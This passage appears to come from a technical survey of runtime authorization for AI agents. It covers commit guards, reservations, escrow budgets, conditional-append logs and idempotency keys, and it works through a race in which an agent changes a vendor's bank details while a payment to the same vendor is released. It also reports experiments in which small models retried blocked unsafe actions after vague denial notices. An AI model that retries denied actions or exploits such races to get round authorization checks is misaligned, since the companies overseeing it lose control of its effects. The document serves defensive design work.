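- deleting an artifact after another job has started to refer to it
- granting a role after its approval has expired
- promoting a data snapshot when a newer one is already in use
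- replacing a password or key while another replacement is under way
- adding workers after the quota has run out

All five got past the predicate guard in all 20 trials, as the test's design guaranteed. The version guard stopped the expired approval, the newer snapshot and the second replacement, because each changed the record the agent had read. It missed the new reference and the exhausted quota, which were in other tables.

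The version guard therefore blocks harmful edits that nobody thought of, as well as harmless ones, as long as they touch the same record. A company could reasonably use both guards for a payment, where a mistake is worse than a retry, but the predicate guard alone may be enough for an action that the company can easily undo.

Testing does not always reveal a missing condition. When Zheng and colleagues removed the record integrity check, no unsafe writes followed, because the check for duplicate actions happened to catch the same cases. When they removed both, unsafe writes appeared in a quarter of the trials where an earlier attempt had partly succeeded. A missing integrity check could therefore go unnoticed until a developer simplified the duplicate check.

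### Commit-time authorization in 2026

Several systems from 2026 apply commit guards to agents' permissions. ATR, a prototype by Lyu and colleagues, tries to combine the broad coverage of version checks with the precision of predicates. It uses version changes only as a signal for a closer check. In their example, an agent has proposed an £80 refund under a £100 limit. The customer's display name might change, the limit might fall to £90 or £50, or another worker might issue the refund first. Each change raises a version number, but only the £50 limit and the duplicate refund make the agent's decision wrong.

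ATR stores the conditions that justify each pending action and the facts those conditions depend on. When a fact changes, it checks only the affected conditions. It then keeps the action, refreshes some unimportant data, has the agent replan, or blocks the action. ATR gave the intended answer in all 210,000 test runs, but these runs repeated only 15 cases, and the researchers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers. When they removed the one dependency that mattered from a random 1%, 5% or 10% of unsafe trials, 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of harmful actions got through, respectively.

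In another of their tests, a refund policy changed after ATR had validated the action but before the write. The policy was not part of the record being written, so a guard that tested only the order's version let the refund through in all 100 repetitions. When the guard also tested the policy's version in the same atomic step, it rejected all 100.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a stricter requirement, commit-time authorization, under which at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect must exist at the moment of commit. Completeness matters when there are several approvals. Suppose a ticket is now at version 8. Approval 3 is still valid but covers version 7, while approval 4 covers version 8 but its owner has revoked it. If a program tests separately whether some approval is valid and whether some approval matches the current version, both tests pass, although no valid approval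 covers version 8. His system, CommitGate, requires all the evidence to belong to the same approval.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) uses a single version number for all of an agent's authority. For example, an agent queues a trading order while its authority is at version 41. New evidence then lowers its trading limit and moves its authority to version 42, so the guard rejects the queued order. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

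These systems mainly address permissions and facts that change while an action is pending. In run 8, both calls remain permitted until one commits. To catch the conflict, a deployer would have to add the scope's version, or an equivalent condition on the history, to the facts that the guard tests.

### After an abort

An abort means the history changed, so the software has to decide again. It can do this without the model by rereading the history and applying the rule to the same call. It must not simply repeat the final write with the new version number, because that would skip the rule.

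A denial means that the rule forbids the call, and the model needs to find that out. Zheng and colleagues tested how the wording of a refusal affects what models do next. They took 1,839 blocked actions that would still have been unsafe on a second attempt, and gave four small models different notices:

| What the notice contained | Models that tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, plus data from a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
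| The version has changed, plus the current data | 26.6% |
| A required condition has failed, plus the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from supplying current data and saying that a condition had failed. Naming the condition lowered the retry rate by another 3.6 percentage points, less than the 5 points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference. The models also varied a lot, and with the least informative notice, Llama-3.2-3B retried 96.5% of the time and Phi-4-mini 21.8%. Every retry in this experiment was wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether the clearer notices would also discourage a model from retrying when it should.

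Naming an alternative also helps. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks, agents had instructions to publish to a test environment if they lost approval for the production system. After a silent revocation and a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to the test environment in 11 of 12 cases and stopped in the other. A useful denial in run 8 would therefore say that the purchasing agent changed V17's bank details on 1 March, that it is not allowed to pay V17 until 31 March, and that another principal can release the payment.

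Repeated aborts can prevent a permitted call from ever finishing, which programmers call starvation. The formula from the section on overlapping calls shows how quickly this becomes a problem. If conflicting calls commit at random at a rate of *r* per second, and an attempt takes *w* seconds from reading the history to committing, the attempt succeeds with probability e^(−rw). The average number of attempts is then

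$$\frac{1}{e^{-rw}} = e^{rw}.$$

With one conflicting commit per second, an action that takes 0.4 seconds per attempt needs about 1.5 attempts on average. If the model has to run again for 5 seconds each time, the average rises to 148. If the software repeats only the 5 ms decision, the first retry almost always succeeds. This is a strong reason not to rerun the model after an abort.

Many simultaneous calls can also starve each other. In one of Santos-Grueiro's load tests, groups of sixteen workers tried to change the same record, each with permission for its current version. In all 600 groups, one write succeeded and the other fifteen aborted. If the workers whose writes aborted all retried together and one succeeded in each round, the sixteen writes would take 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 attempts, and the last worker would need all sixteen rounds.

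When serializable transactions conflict, PostgreSQL reduces the problem by aborting one that can be retried immediately without failing in the same way. A slow transaction can still fail repeatedly as new competitors arrive. After two or three failed attempts, the software can instead lock the scope's row before reading the history. Every competing call must update that row, so the others wait, and the call holding the lock can finish if the rule allows it.

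## Reserving an action before carrying it out

With a reservation, the software enters a claim on the action in the history, runs the tool, and then confirms or releases the claim. Entering the claim takes milliseconds. Reservations suit a payment that runs through the bank's own system or waits two days for a manager, where locks and commit guards are of little use. A lock on V17 has to last as long as the tool runs, and a commit guard works only if the effect happens in the same atomic step as the test.

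A claim starts as pending and ends in one of three other states:

| State | Meaning | Does it block a conflicting call? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The decision point has allowed the action, but the software has no final result yet | yes |
| Confirmed | The action has happened | yes, for 30 days |
| Released | The action has not happened and will not | no |
| Expired | Time ran out before anyone confirmed or released the claim | no |

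A confirmed claim is an ordinary history entry. Its 30 days should start when the action happens, because counting from the claim would lift the block three days early if a manager took three days to approve. A pending claim blocks conflicting calls however old it is.

The program now has two parts:

```
with locks(scopes_of(call)):
    past = history.read(principal, vendor, days=30,
                        include_pending=True)
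    decision = decision_point.check(call, past)
    if decision == "allow":
        claim = history.add(principal, call, vendor, "pending")

if decision == "allow":
    result = run_tool(call)
    if result.succeeded:
        history.confirm(claim)
    elif result.certainly_not_done:
        history.release(claim)
```

If the tool's answer leaves open whether the action happened, the claim stays pending until someone finds out. With the timings used before, run 8 looks like this:

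| Time | 8a: `change_bank_details(V17)` | 8b: `release_payment(V17)` | History for V17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The software locks the scope and reads the history | | empty |
| 5 ms | Allow; the software enters the claim, unlocks the scope and starts the tool | | change (pending) |
| 120 ms | | The software locks the scope and reads the history | change (pending) |
| 125 ms | | Deny | change (pending) |
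| 405 ms | The tool finishes; the software confirms the claim | | change (confirmed) |

The decision point denies the payment while the change is still under way, before either has taken effect. 8b gets its answer after 5 ms, instead of the 290 ms it would have waited with a lock held for the whole call.

### Entering the claim and checking the rule in one step

The lock is now held only briefly, but it still has to cover both the check and the writing of the new entry. Otherwise, two calls could both pass the check and record pending claims, and the race would still occur, but between claims instead of effects.

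The duties table from the previous section, with its uniqueness constraint on principal and vendor, can do the same job without a separate lock. Because one entry may represent several payments, it must also count the open claims. Otherwise, releasing the claim for one failed payment would allow a change to V17 while another payment was still in progress.

Other systems for agents combine the check and the claim. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol, checks an agent's spending limits and reserves the amount in one step, and processes no other request in between. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) uses a compare-and-swap, which changes a stored value only if it still has the expected value. If several workers present the same permission at once, at most one can move it from "issued" to "prepared".

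Syed and Silaghi (2026), in *Pollard*, compared reservations with three weaker ways of counting use. Pollard is a Python library that wraps an agent's model and tool calls and charges them to shared budgets. The tests ran groups of parallel processes against one PostgreSQL database, with requests deliberately timed to coincide. No budget went over its limit in the 122 groups whose workers held their reservations to the end. The three weaker counters each exceeded their limits by a total of 280 units. One counted use only afterwards, one relied on a local lock, and one counted completed use but ignored open reservations. A rule that reads only confirmed actions would have the same flaw as the last counter.

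Reservations can also cause unnecessary denials. Suppose the bank rejects V17's new account number at 405 ms and the software releases the claim. 8b's payment was then denied because of a change that never happened, so no order of the two effects explains the denial. The denial is correct only if entering and releasing a claim themselves count as changes to the history. To avoid such denials, a company can instead use a hold, which is a stored claim on a whole scope that makes conflicting calls wait for the outcome.

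### Exclusive actions and amounts

The claim in run 8 is exclusive, so while a change is pending, the software must refuse every payment to V17 by the same principal, however small. A claim on an amount uses up only part of a limit, so many can be open at once if their sum is within the limit.

*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes a way for databases to reserve amounts, modeled on escrow accounts in banking, which set money aside for one deal and leave the rest of a company's funds available. For each quantity, the database keeps the lowest and highest values that could result from the open requests, any of which may still succeed or fail. It grants a new request only if the lowest value would stay within the limit.

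Take a team with a budget of 10 credits, of which it has spent 9. Two agents, A and B, each want to spend 1:

| Event | Lowest possible remainder | Highest possible remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Before any request | 1 | 1 |
| A reserves 1 credit | 0 | 1 |
| B asks for 1 credit; the database refuses, because the lowest value would be −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A's purchase succeeds | 0 | 0 |
| Or A's purchase fails | 1 | 1 |

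Pollard applies the same test in a different form. If $B$ is the amount already spent, $e_j$ the open reservations, $e$ the new request and $L$ the limit, the database admits the request only if

$$B + \sum_j e_j + e \le L.$$

For A this gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, which fits, and for B it gives 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, which doesn't.

An agent's budget should also exclude a pending refund until the money arrives. In O'Neil's example, a warehouse has 100 items, with pending withdrawals of 50 and 20 and a pending return of 30. The final stock could be anywhere from 30 to 130. The return raises only the maximum, so nobody can reserve those 30 items until they arrive.

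O'Neil also gives a test that isn't limited to amounts. The system may promise an update only if it could carry it out at any later time, in any order, with any subset of the updates it has already promised. Under this test, the system in run 8 has to refuse a payment while a change is pending, because the payment is acceptable only if the change fails. Two payments to V17 are acceptable in every combination, so both can be pending at once.

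The test sometimes refuses a request that would have turned out fine. O'Neil considered letting such requests wait, as an earlier method by Reuter did, but waiting can cause deadlocks that are very hard to detect. He argues that unnecessary refusals are rare in business, because a product is usually either in plentiful supply or gone, with only a short period in between. A conflict-of-duty rule has no period of plentiful supply. Every overlap between a change and a payment is a borderline case, so exclusive claims should cause proportionally more unnecessary refusals than budgets do.

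An agent may not know in advance how much an action will cost. In O'Neil's method, a transaction can reserve more than it needs and return the rest when it commits, as with an advance on travel expenses. Pollard reserves an estimate and replaces it with the measured cost. If a call reserves 1 credit and costs 1.3, spending can exceed the budget by 0.3 credits. Syed and Silaghi show that the total excess can't be larger than the sum of such underestimates. Higher estimates reduce the excess, but other agents can't use the extra credits until they are returned.

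### Waiting for a manager

The longer an action waits, the more a reservation matters. Suppose agent A asks to spend one credit when the team has spent 9 of its 10, and the rules send the request to a manager. While she is reading it, agent B spends the last credit. If she then approves A's request, the software must either let the team's spending reach 11 or check the budget again and reject a purchase she has just approved.

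O'Neil considered a similar case. A clerk works out a price for a customer, confirms that the goods are in stock, and waits for the customer to decide. If somebody else buys the goods in the meantime, the customer and the clerk will think the software is broken. An escrow request prevents this by setting the goods aside without locking the whole stock record.

Approvals go stale much faster in some systems than in others. *Approved Too Late* (2026) compared verdicts before and after the same delay in five simulated systems that adjust their own operation. Depending on the system, 5.3% to 48.4% of the verdicts changed. A company therefore can't set a safe maximum age for approvals without knowing how fast the underlying facts change.

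Peng tested four ways of handling the wait for a manager's approval in MasuGate and its baselines: keeping a global lock, rechecking when the manager answers, placing a hold on the affected budget, and reserving the amount. In a small test, one transfer waited a second for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competing for the same budget arrived.

- With the global lock, the approval survived, but none of the 16 unrelated transfers could finish before the manager answered.
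- With rechecking, all 16 finished, but so did the competitor, and the approved transfer no longer fitted the budget.
- With a hold or a reservation, all 16 finished and the approval survived. The hold made the competitor wait about a second before denying it, while the reservation denied it before the manager had answered.

A larger test used 64 clients and up to 64 teams, with 10% of transfers waiting a second for approval. The last three columns give the share of unrelated transfers that finished within that second:

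| Arrangement | Approvals lost | Unrelated work, 8 teams | Unrelated work, 16 teams | Unrelated work, 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock kept during the wait | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Global lock, recheck at the end | 100% | 100% | 89.5% | 13.9% |
| MasuGate, recheck at the end | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| MasuGate with holds | 0% | 100% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| MasuGate with reservations | 0% | 100% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

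The losses reached 100% because the test was designed so that competitors used up the budget behind every pending approval. In a company, most approvals would probably have no competitor, and rechecking would then lose few of them. Peng attributes the slow progress with many teams to queueing in the prototype and database overhead. That seems right, since even rechecking, which preserves nothing, finished only 18.0% of the unrelated work at 64 teams. Reservations preserved the approvals but finished about a third less of the unrelated work than rechecking did. The main drawback of reservations is that they can turn away a competitor for the sake of a purchase that the manager then refuses. This never happened in the test, because every approval that kept its budget went through.

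A reservation helps only with the part of the history that it covers. Peng also simulated 256 purchasing workflows, a fifth of which needed approval. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checked and charged each agent's daily cost in one step before the wait for approval, which amounts to a reservation, and no agent exceeded its daily limit. But the toolkit checked team budgets and stock beforehand without reserving them, and on average 2.6 of its 14.2 approvals went stale. MasuGate with reservations reserved all three quantities, and none of its average of 13.8 approvals went stale.

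### What to check after the approval

Facts other than the reserved amount can change during the wait. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves the payment of invoice 4711 and the company then blocks the vendor. The approval applied to the earlier state, so it no longer authorizes the payment. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter rule that cancels any open reservation when the policy or the relevant state changes before the action commits. This rule is safer, but a minor edit to the policy could cancel a week of approved purchases.

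The software should therefore check the remaining rules again when the manager answers, without counting the action's own reservation against it. If 9 credits are spent and A's reservation for 1 is still open, a recheck that counts both the reservation and A's request gets 11 and refuses the purchase. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that avoids this. It runs an approved action through all its checks again, including checks of permissions that may have changed, with a marker that prevents the action from reserving the cost twice. A guard for wireless networks, described in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026), didn't distinguish a party's own lease from another's. It blocked every observed attempt to send a command during another party's exclusive lease, but it also refused 368 requests from parties that held the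 lease themselves.

The agent also needs to know that reserving an action doesn't mean it has succeeded. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) warns of an agent that notes "order placed" before the database has confirmed the order. If the order then fails, the agent plans its next steps as if it had gone through. The tool should reply "pending" until the outcome is known.

### Abandoned claims and expiry

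If 8a's program crashes at 200 ms, its claim stays pending. Nobody confirms it, so the 30 days never start, and the purchasing agent can't pay V17 at all.

The usual remedy is an expiry time, as with a lease on a lock. *LAP* (2026), a protocol for agents that operate laboratory instruments, grants exclusive reservations that end unless the holder renews them. Pollard automatically renews a running call's reservation after about a third of the reservation's duration, which leaves time to retry if a renewal fails.

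Letting claims expire reduces safety somewhat, as with a lease, because a suspended program can resume after its claim has expired and still carry out the action. Syed and Silaghi deliberately caused this failure by suspending two workers. Other workers reused the expired share of the budget, the suspended ones then finished their calls, and the total went over the limit. Pollard's guarantee explicitly excludes such cases. Longer expiry times make these cases rarer but leave V17 blocked for longer after a real crash.

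Other systems don't free a reservation just because time has passed. *Agent libOS* (2026) doesn't treat a timeout or a dead process as evidence that an action didn't happen. After a crash, it releases a reservation only if the external call certainly hadn't started. If the call may have started, it keeps the reservation or counts it as used. *AESP* likewise keeps the money reserved once a signed transaction has left the signing component, because the agent could still send it. Keeping the reservation prevents the overlap but can leave a vendor blocked until a person investigates.

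A company can get most of both benefits by letting claims expire only before the tool starts. This takes one more state, "dispatched", and two statements that compete for the same row:

```
-- just before running the tool
UPDATE claims SET state = 'dispatched'
WHERE id = :claim AND state = 'pending';

-- in a clean-up job
UPDATE claims SET state = 'expired'
WHERE id = :claim AND state = 'pending' AND deadline < now();
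```

Both statements require the claim to be pending, so only one can succeed. If the first statement changes no row, the claim has expired and the tool must not run. A claim past its deadline still counts until the clean-up job marks it as expired, and a dispatched claim counts until someone establishes the result. This works well for approvals because nearly all the waiting happens before dispatch. However, if a program crashes immediately after the first statement, it leaves a claim that no timer will clear, even though the tool never started.

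### Claims that nobody uses

An agent can block others without crashing if it reserves more than it uses. Suppose the purchasing agent starts a run by claiming the right to change bank details for forty vendors, in case any of them has sent a new account number. Only two have, but the agent can't pay the other 38 either until its claims on them end. Similarly, if an agent reserves 5 credits from a shared budget and spends 1, its whole team can't use the other 4 until the reservation ends.

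The simplest remedy is to accept a claim only for a specific call with all its arguments, just before the agent makes the call. The agent then can't reserve later steps, so it may finish half a job and find the other half forbidden. A limit on the number of open claims per principal is less strict, but a large batch of legitimate changes could exceed it.

A system could also charge agents for unused claims. In *Right to History*, when a person rejects a held action or the wait times out, the system keeps 20% of the reserved cost and returns the rest. This discourages speculative claims, but it also penalizes an agent whose reasonable request timed out because the manager was on holiday. An exclusive claim has no natural price, so a company would have to set one, for example by counting each claim against a daily allowance.

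Under *LAP*, a refused agent also learns who holds the instrument and when the reservation ends, so it can queue or do something else. In run 8, the holder is another sub-agent of the same purchasing agent. If 8b learns that 8a's change is only pending, the orchestrator can decide that the payment is more urgent, withdraw the change before its tool starts, and try the payment again. With only a "denied" message, the orchestrator would not know it had this option. When the agents act for different principals, naming the holder reveals who is working on which vendor, which some companies may want to keep private.

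### Claims that leave nobody for the next step

A claim can satisfy every rule and still prevent the company from finishing its work. *Obstruction-Free Authorization Enforcement* (Basin, Burri and Karjoth, 2011) gives an example. A workflow starts with task t1 and continues with either t2 or t3. User u1 may do all three tasks, user u2 may do only t1, and nobody may do both t1 and t2. If u1 does t1, nobody may do t2. The workflow can still continue with t3, but it has lost an option the business intended it to have. Basin and colleagues call this an obstruction.

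Run 8 can have a worse outcome. Suppose V17 needs both a new account number and a payment this month. The purchasing agent may do either, while a second agent, which maintains vendor records, may change only bank details. If 8a claims the change first, no agent can pay V17 for 30 days.

The remedy is to look ahead and refuse u1 the first task. In run 8, this means refusing to let the purchasing agent make the change and leaving it to the other agent. An empty history is then no longer enough to allow the purchasing agent to change V17's bank details, and the company has less choice about who does the work. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (2017) discusses a related question, whether a workflow can still finish when some users are absent. If the other agent is offline, refusing the purchasing agent means that nobody updates V17's account.

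Looking ahead can also take a lot of computation. Basin and colleagues prove that deciding whether a workflow can be enforced without obstructions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Their faster approximation works well when there are many users and permissions are spread evenly among them. With two duties and a handful of agents, software can try every assignment.

The look-ahead also limits how much agents can do in parallel. Whether someone can still pay V17 depends on what every eligible principal has done or claimed, so the look-ahead has to read all their entries in the same atomic step that enters the new claim. The scope of that step grows from one principal's entries for a vendor to all entries for that vendor, and agents that could previously work on V17 independently have to take turns while the software checks each claim.

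## Recording the decision and the effect together

Reservations keep the history correct while a tool runs, but they need extra states and a clean-up job. If the tool only changes records in the same database as the history, the software can avoid both by committing the decision, the history entry and the effect in one transaction, so that either all three are saved or none is. The history is then a transactional decision log, which stores the authorization decisions and provides the input to the authorization rules.

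For the change of bank details in run 8, the transaction could look like this:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT pg_advisory_xact_lock(key('purchasing-agent:V17'));
-- read the log and apply the rule; here it allows the change
UPDATE vendors SET account = :new_account WHERE id = 'V17';
INSERT INTO decision_log
  (request, principal, vendor, action, decision, rule_version, at)
VALUES (:request, 'purchasing-agent', 'V17', 'change',
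        'allow', 12, clock_timestamp());
COMMIT;
```

If the rule forbids the change, the program skips the update and records a denial. The program still needs the lock or a commit guard, because two atomic transactions can both read an empty log.

MasuGate's transaction mode records the decision and the effect together. According to Peng and Wu, each record links the request, the rule, the facts that the rule read, the decision and the effect. He and Yu likewise commit a receipt together with each effect, so an agent that loses its connection can look for the receipt to find out whether its order went through. Their prototype prevented every anomaly in 28 constructed histories and added an average of 3.22 ms per commit.

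### Effect first or record first

A bank payment can't be part of the company's database transaction. The program has to pay and record in separate steps, in either order, and it can crash between them.

| Order | What a crash in between leaves behind | Consequence in run 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect, then record | An action that is missing from the history | 8a has changed the bank details, but 8b's check doesn't find the change, and the money goes out |
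| Record, then effect | An entry for an action that never happened | The agent can't pay V17 for 30 days, although its bank details are the same as before |

For a conflict-of-duty rule, the safe order is to record the decision before running the tool. A false entry delays a payment until another principal makes it or somebody investigates and removes the entry, while a missing entry can cost the company the money. Even without a crash, running the tool first leaves the gap between the check and the record open for as long as the tool runs.

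Rules that require a past event need the opposite order. Suppose the company pays only vendors whose identity it has verified in the last 30 days. If the software records a verification and crashes before carrying it out, the agent may pay an unverified vendor.

Both kinds of rule can depend on the same action. A payment to V17 blocks a change to its bank details, and it might also be required before V17's account can be closed. A reservation works for both rules because the conflict-of-duty rule counts pending entries, while the account-closing rule counts only confirmed ones.

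### Conditional append

The log can also replace the lock. Each entry has a number, and a writer can add entry *n* + 1 only if entry *n* is still the last one and the writer read it before deciding. Programmers call this a conditional append. A uniqueness constraint on the entry number is enough to enforce it, because two writers that both read up to entry *n* will both try to insert *n* + 1, and the database will accept only one.

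Suppose the company has one log for everything, and its last entry is number 41:

| Time | 8a: `change_bank_details(V17)` | 8b: `release_payment(V17)` | Last entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Reads the log up to 41 | | 41 |
| 2 ms | | Reads the log up to 41 | 41 |
| 5 ms | Allow; appends entry 42 | | 42 |
| 7 ms | | Allow; tries to append entry 42, and the database refuses | 42 |
| 12 ms | | Has read entry 42 and decided again: deny | 42 |

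Neither tool runs until its call is in the log. After a refusal, the software must apply the rule again, as it must after any abort.

Each allowed call is therefore consistent with all the entries before it. In the notation used earlier for policy-state serializability, with *P* for the rules and *c* for the call at position *n* + 1, its decision is

$$d_{n+1} = P(c_{n+1}, \text{entries } 1 \ldots n) = \text{allow}.$$

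The log's order is the serial order that the definition requires, as long as the effects match the entries. Denials don't change the history, so the software can record them separately, along with the number of the last log entry it read.

A single log makes many appends fail unnecessarily. If somebody pays V18 while 8a's decision is under way, 8a's append fails even though the payment is irrelevant to that decision. With 100 other appends per second at random times and a decision time of 5 ms, about 39% of attempts would fail (1 − e^(−0.5)). Successful writers also have to take turns reading, deciding and appending, which limits the log to 200 allowed calls per second.

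With one log per scope, the constraint covers the scope and the number together:

```
INSERT INTO decision_log (scope, position, action, decision)
VALUES ('purchasing-agent:V17', 1, 'payment', 'allow');
-- fails if another call has already taken position 1
```

The method doesn't need a row prepared in advance, because both calls in run 8 try to take position 1 if V17's log is empty. A payment to V18 goes into a different log and doesn't interfere. A program that has read an outdated copy of the log also fails safely, because the position it tries to use is already taken.

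A call that falls under several rules may have to append to several logs, and it must do so in one transaction. Otherwise it could be recorded in the log for V17 but not in the log for the team's budget. Separate logs also don't show which of two unrelated decisions came first, so an auditor who needs that order has to rely on timestamps.

### Signatures and hash chains

Many proposed agent logs are designed to be hard to falsify. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends append-only storage, hash-chained records and anchoring in a public log, because an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. Each entry in a hash chain contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks its link to the next. A digital signature shows who issued an entry and that nobody has altered it since.

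None of this prevents the race. Suppose the decision point allows both calls in run 8 and signs both decisions, and a logging service then adds them to the chain as entries 42 and 43. Every signature is valid and every hash matches. An auditor can later prove that the company allowed a change and then a payment, but the money has already been paid out.

The hash chain records the order in which entries arrived, not what each decision was based on. It can serve as a conditional append if the decision point includes the hash of the last entry it read before deciding, and the log rejects any entry whose hash is out of date. If the logging service instead fills in the hash on arrival, it will accept both decisions even if both were based on the same last entry, and the resulting log can look identical to one from the first design.

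An audit log may also lack the details that an authorization check needs. *Guarded Commits* (2026) warns that "Logs are not commit predicates" and gives the example of an entry that records Alice's approval but not which version of the work she approved or which policy applied. The proposed system instead stores each approval as a structured record and checks it against the pending action at commit. Only the component that makes this check holds the password or key for the external action.

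An audit log can also contain too much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a complete log may include personal data and the agent's intermediate reasoning, which makes it attractive to attackers. The rule in run 8 needs only the principal, the vendor, the action, its state and the date, so the company can keep these in a small table and restrict access to the rest of the log.

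### MasuGate's procurement experiment

Peng and Wu's simulation of 256 purchasing workflows, whose approvals the previous section described, shows what can happen when software updates one part of the history atomically and leaves the rest unprotected. Each workflow chooses an item and checks the agent's daily cost, the team's budget, the stock and whether the purchase needs approval. It then waits 50 ms to imitate a model's reasoning, or a second for a manager, before placing the order.

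The workflows ran on 32 clients and shared 8 teams and 16 items. Each cost $0.10 against a daily limit of $1.00. The busiest user had already spent $0.80, which left room for two more workflows, and the busiest team had room for one more order. The figures are averages over five runs, except for the last column, which gives the highest counts:

| Arrangement | Committed | Valid | Based on stale decisions | Users / teams / items over their limits |
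|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 12.6 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 41.4 | 8 / 8 / 1 |
| MasuGate with transactions | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| MasuGate with reservations | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The toolkit's atomic cost counter kept every user within the daily limit, but team budgets and stock had no such counter. As a result, nearly 18% of the committed workflows were based on stale decisions, and in every run one team and one item exceeded their limits.

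Omnigent also has a daily cost policy, but users overspent. Peng and Wu attribute the overspending to the lack of a link between the decision and its effect. In the worst case, all eight teams exceeded their budgets. Omnigent committed the most workflows, but MasuGate committed more valid ones.

These results depend on how Peng and Wu connected the products to the database. A company that ran the toolkit's decisions inside a locked transaction could probably prevent the stale decisions as well. The workload was also scripted to produce conflicts, so 18% is not a forecast for a real purchasing department. The experiment does show that an atomic counter protects only the quantity it counts. Neither product's cost control would prevent the race in run 8, because a record of costs doesn't include who changed V17's bank details.

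### Tools outside the database

For a payment through a bank, the company can still commit the decision and an instruction to pay in one transaction:

1. The software decides, enters a pending payment in the history, and stores an intent record with the vendor, the amount and an idempotency key.
2. A worker program reads the intent record and calls the bank with that key.
3. The worker stores the bank's answer and confirms or releases the pending entry.
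4. A reconciliation job looks for intent records without an answer and asks the bank what happened.

Peng and Wu outline a similar protocol for MasuGate but leave its design and testing to future work.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, which uses a log of pending effects and idempotency keys, by killing its process 50 times at each of four points. No effect happened twice, but when the process died before the effect, the effect never happened, even if the pending entry was already in the log. A company would therefore need the reconciliation job to pick up abandoned intents. These were unit tests of a single process with a local database, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim the same result for distributed systems.

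The key must exist before the first attempt and stay the same on every retry, since the bank would treat a new key as a new payment. Storing it in the intent record lets the worker reuse it on retries. But a model that gets no answer may request the payment again in a later turn, and the software might then create a second intent with a second key. Deriving the key from something permanent, such as the invoice number, avoids this. The receiver should also check that requests with the same key have the same contents. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* specifies that an exact retry gets the original receipt and a different request with the same identifier is denied.

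Releasing a payment twice sends the money twice, but setting V17's account number twice is harmless unless somebody else has entered a newer number in between. Setting the number is a blind write. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes blind writes, which set a value regardless of the old one, from writes that build on what is already there.

### When the outcome is unknown

Suppose the worker sends the payment to V17 at 10:00:00 and stops waiting for a reply at 10:00:30. The request may never have reached the bank. The bank may have paid, but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be in a queue, in which case the bank will pay in a minute.

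At 10:00:40, 8a asks to change V17's bank details. The decision point has to answer without knowing which of these is true, and the safe assumption depends on the rule:

| Rule | What to assume about the payment |
|---|---|
| Whoever pays a vendor may not change its bank details | It happened |
| A team may not exceed its budget | It happened, for the full amount |
| Nobody may pay the same invoice twice | It happened |
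| Nobody may close a vendor's account before the final payment | It did not happen |

So the payment stays pending in the history, and the decision point denies the change. The software should report "outcome unknown" to the agent. If it reported a failure, the agent might try the payment again or tell the clerk that no money had moved.

The reconciliation job then looks up the idempotency key at the bank. If the bank has paid, the job confirms the entry, and if the bank has permanently rejected the payment, the job releases it. If the bank has no record of the key, the payment may still go through, because the request may still be on its way. The worker can resolve this by resending the request with the same key. If the bank still has a record of the key, it returns the earlier result, and if it never received the request, it pays now. Either way there is one payment, which the pending entry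 already covers. If the company no longer wants to pay, it needs the bank to cancel the key before the entry is released.

Some services offer neither keys nor a way to look up a request. After a crash, the system in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) resends a dispatched action only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it leaves the case for an audit or a compensating action. In run 8, a person would have to check the bank statement, and the entry would block changes until then.

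Lost answers can do considerable harm to agents that lack such protection. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 30 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark with GPT-4.1 and made 10% of tool calls report an error after the tool had already acted. Without a transaction system, the agent completed 30% of the tasks without leaving duplicate or unfinished effects. With Atomix, it completed 63%. When the only fault was some calls silently arriving twice, the agent completed 73% without Atomix.

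### Actions that nobody can undo

Another approach is to let actions go ahead and reverse any that turn out to be wrong. A saga, for example, divides a long job into steps and gives each step a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. If the software detects that it has allowed both calls in run 8, it could restore V17's old account number or try to recall the money.

Compensation doesn't fully restore the company's earlier state. Another principal may have paid V17 at the new account number before the software restored the old one. Restoring the old number also changes bank details, so the rule might forbid the purchasing agent from doing it. The history should keep the original entry and add one for the reversal, because deleting the original would hide that the agent had performed both duties. The company then has to decide whether a reversed payment still blocks a change.

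A disclosure has no compensating action. If an analyst has read the files of Oil Company-A and then those of its competitor, deleting her copies doesn't make her forget them. An AI agent can start a new session without the files, but it can't take back a summary it has already sent. For a Chinese Wall rule, the system must therefore record each access in the history before it returns the file's contents. Some agent frameworks run read-only tools concurrently by default because these tools change nothing. Under a Chinese Wall rule, however, the read itself is the effect that must be controlled, so running reads concurrently can cause the race.

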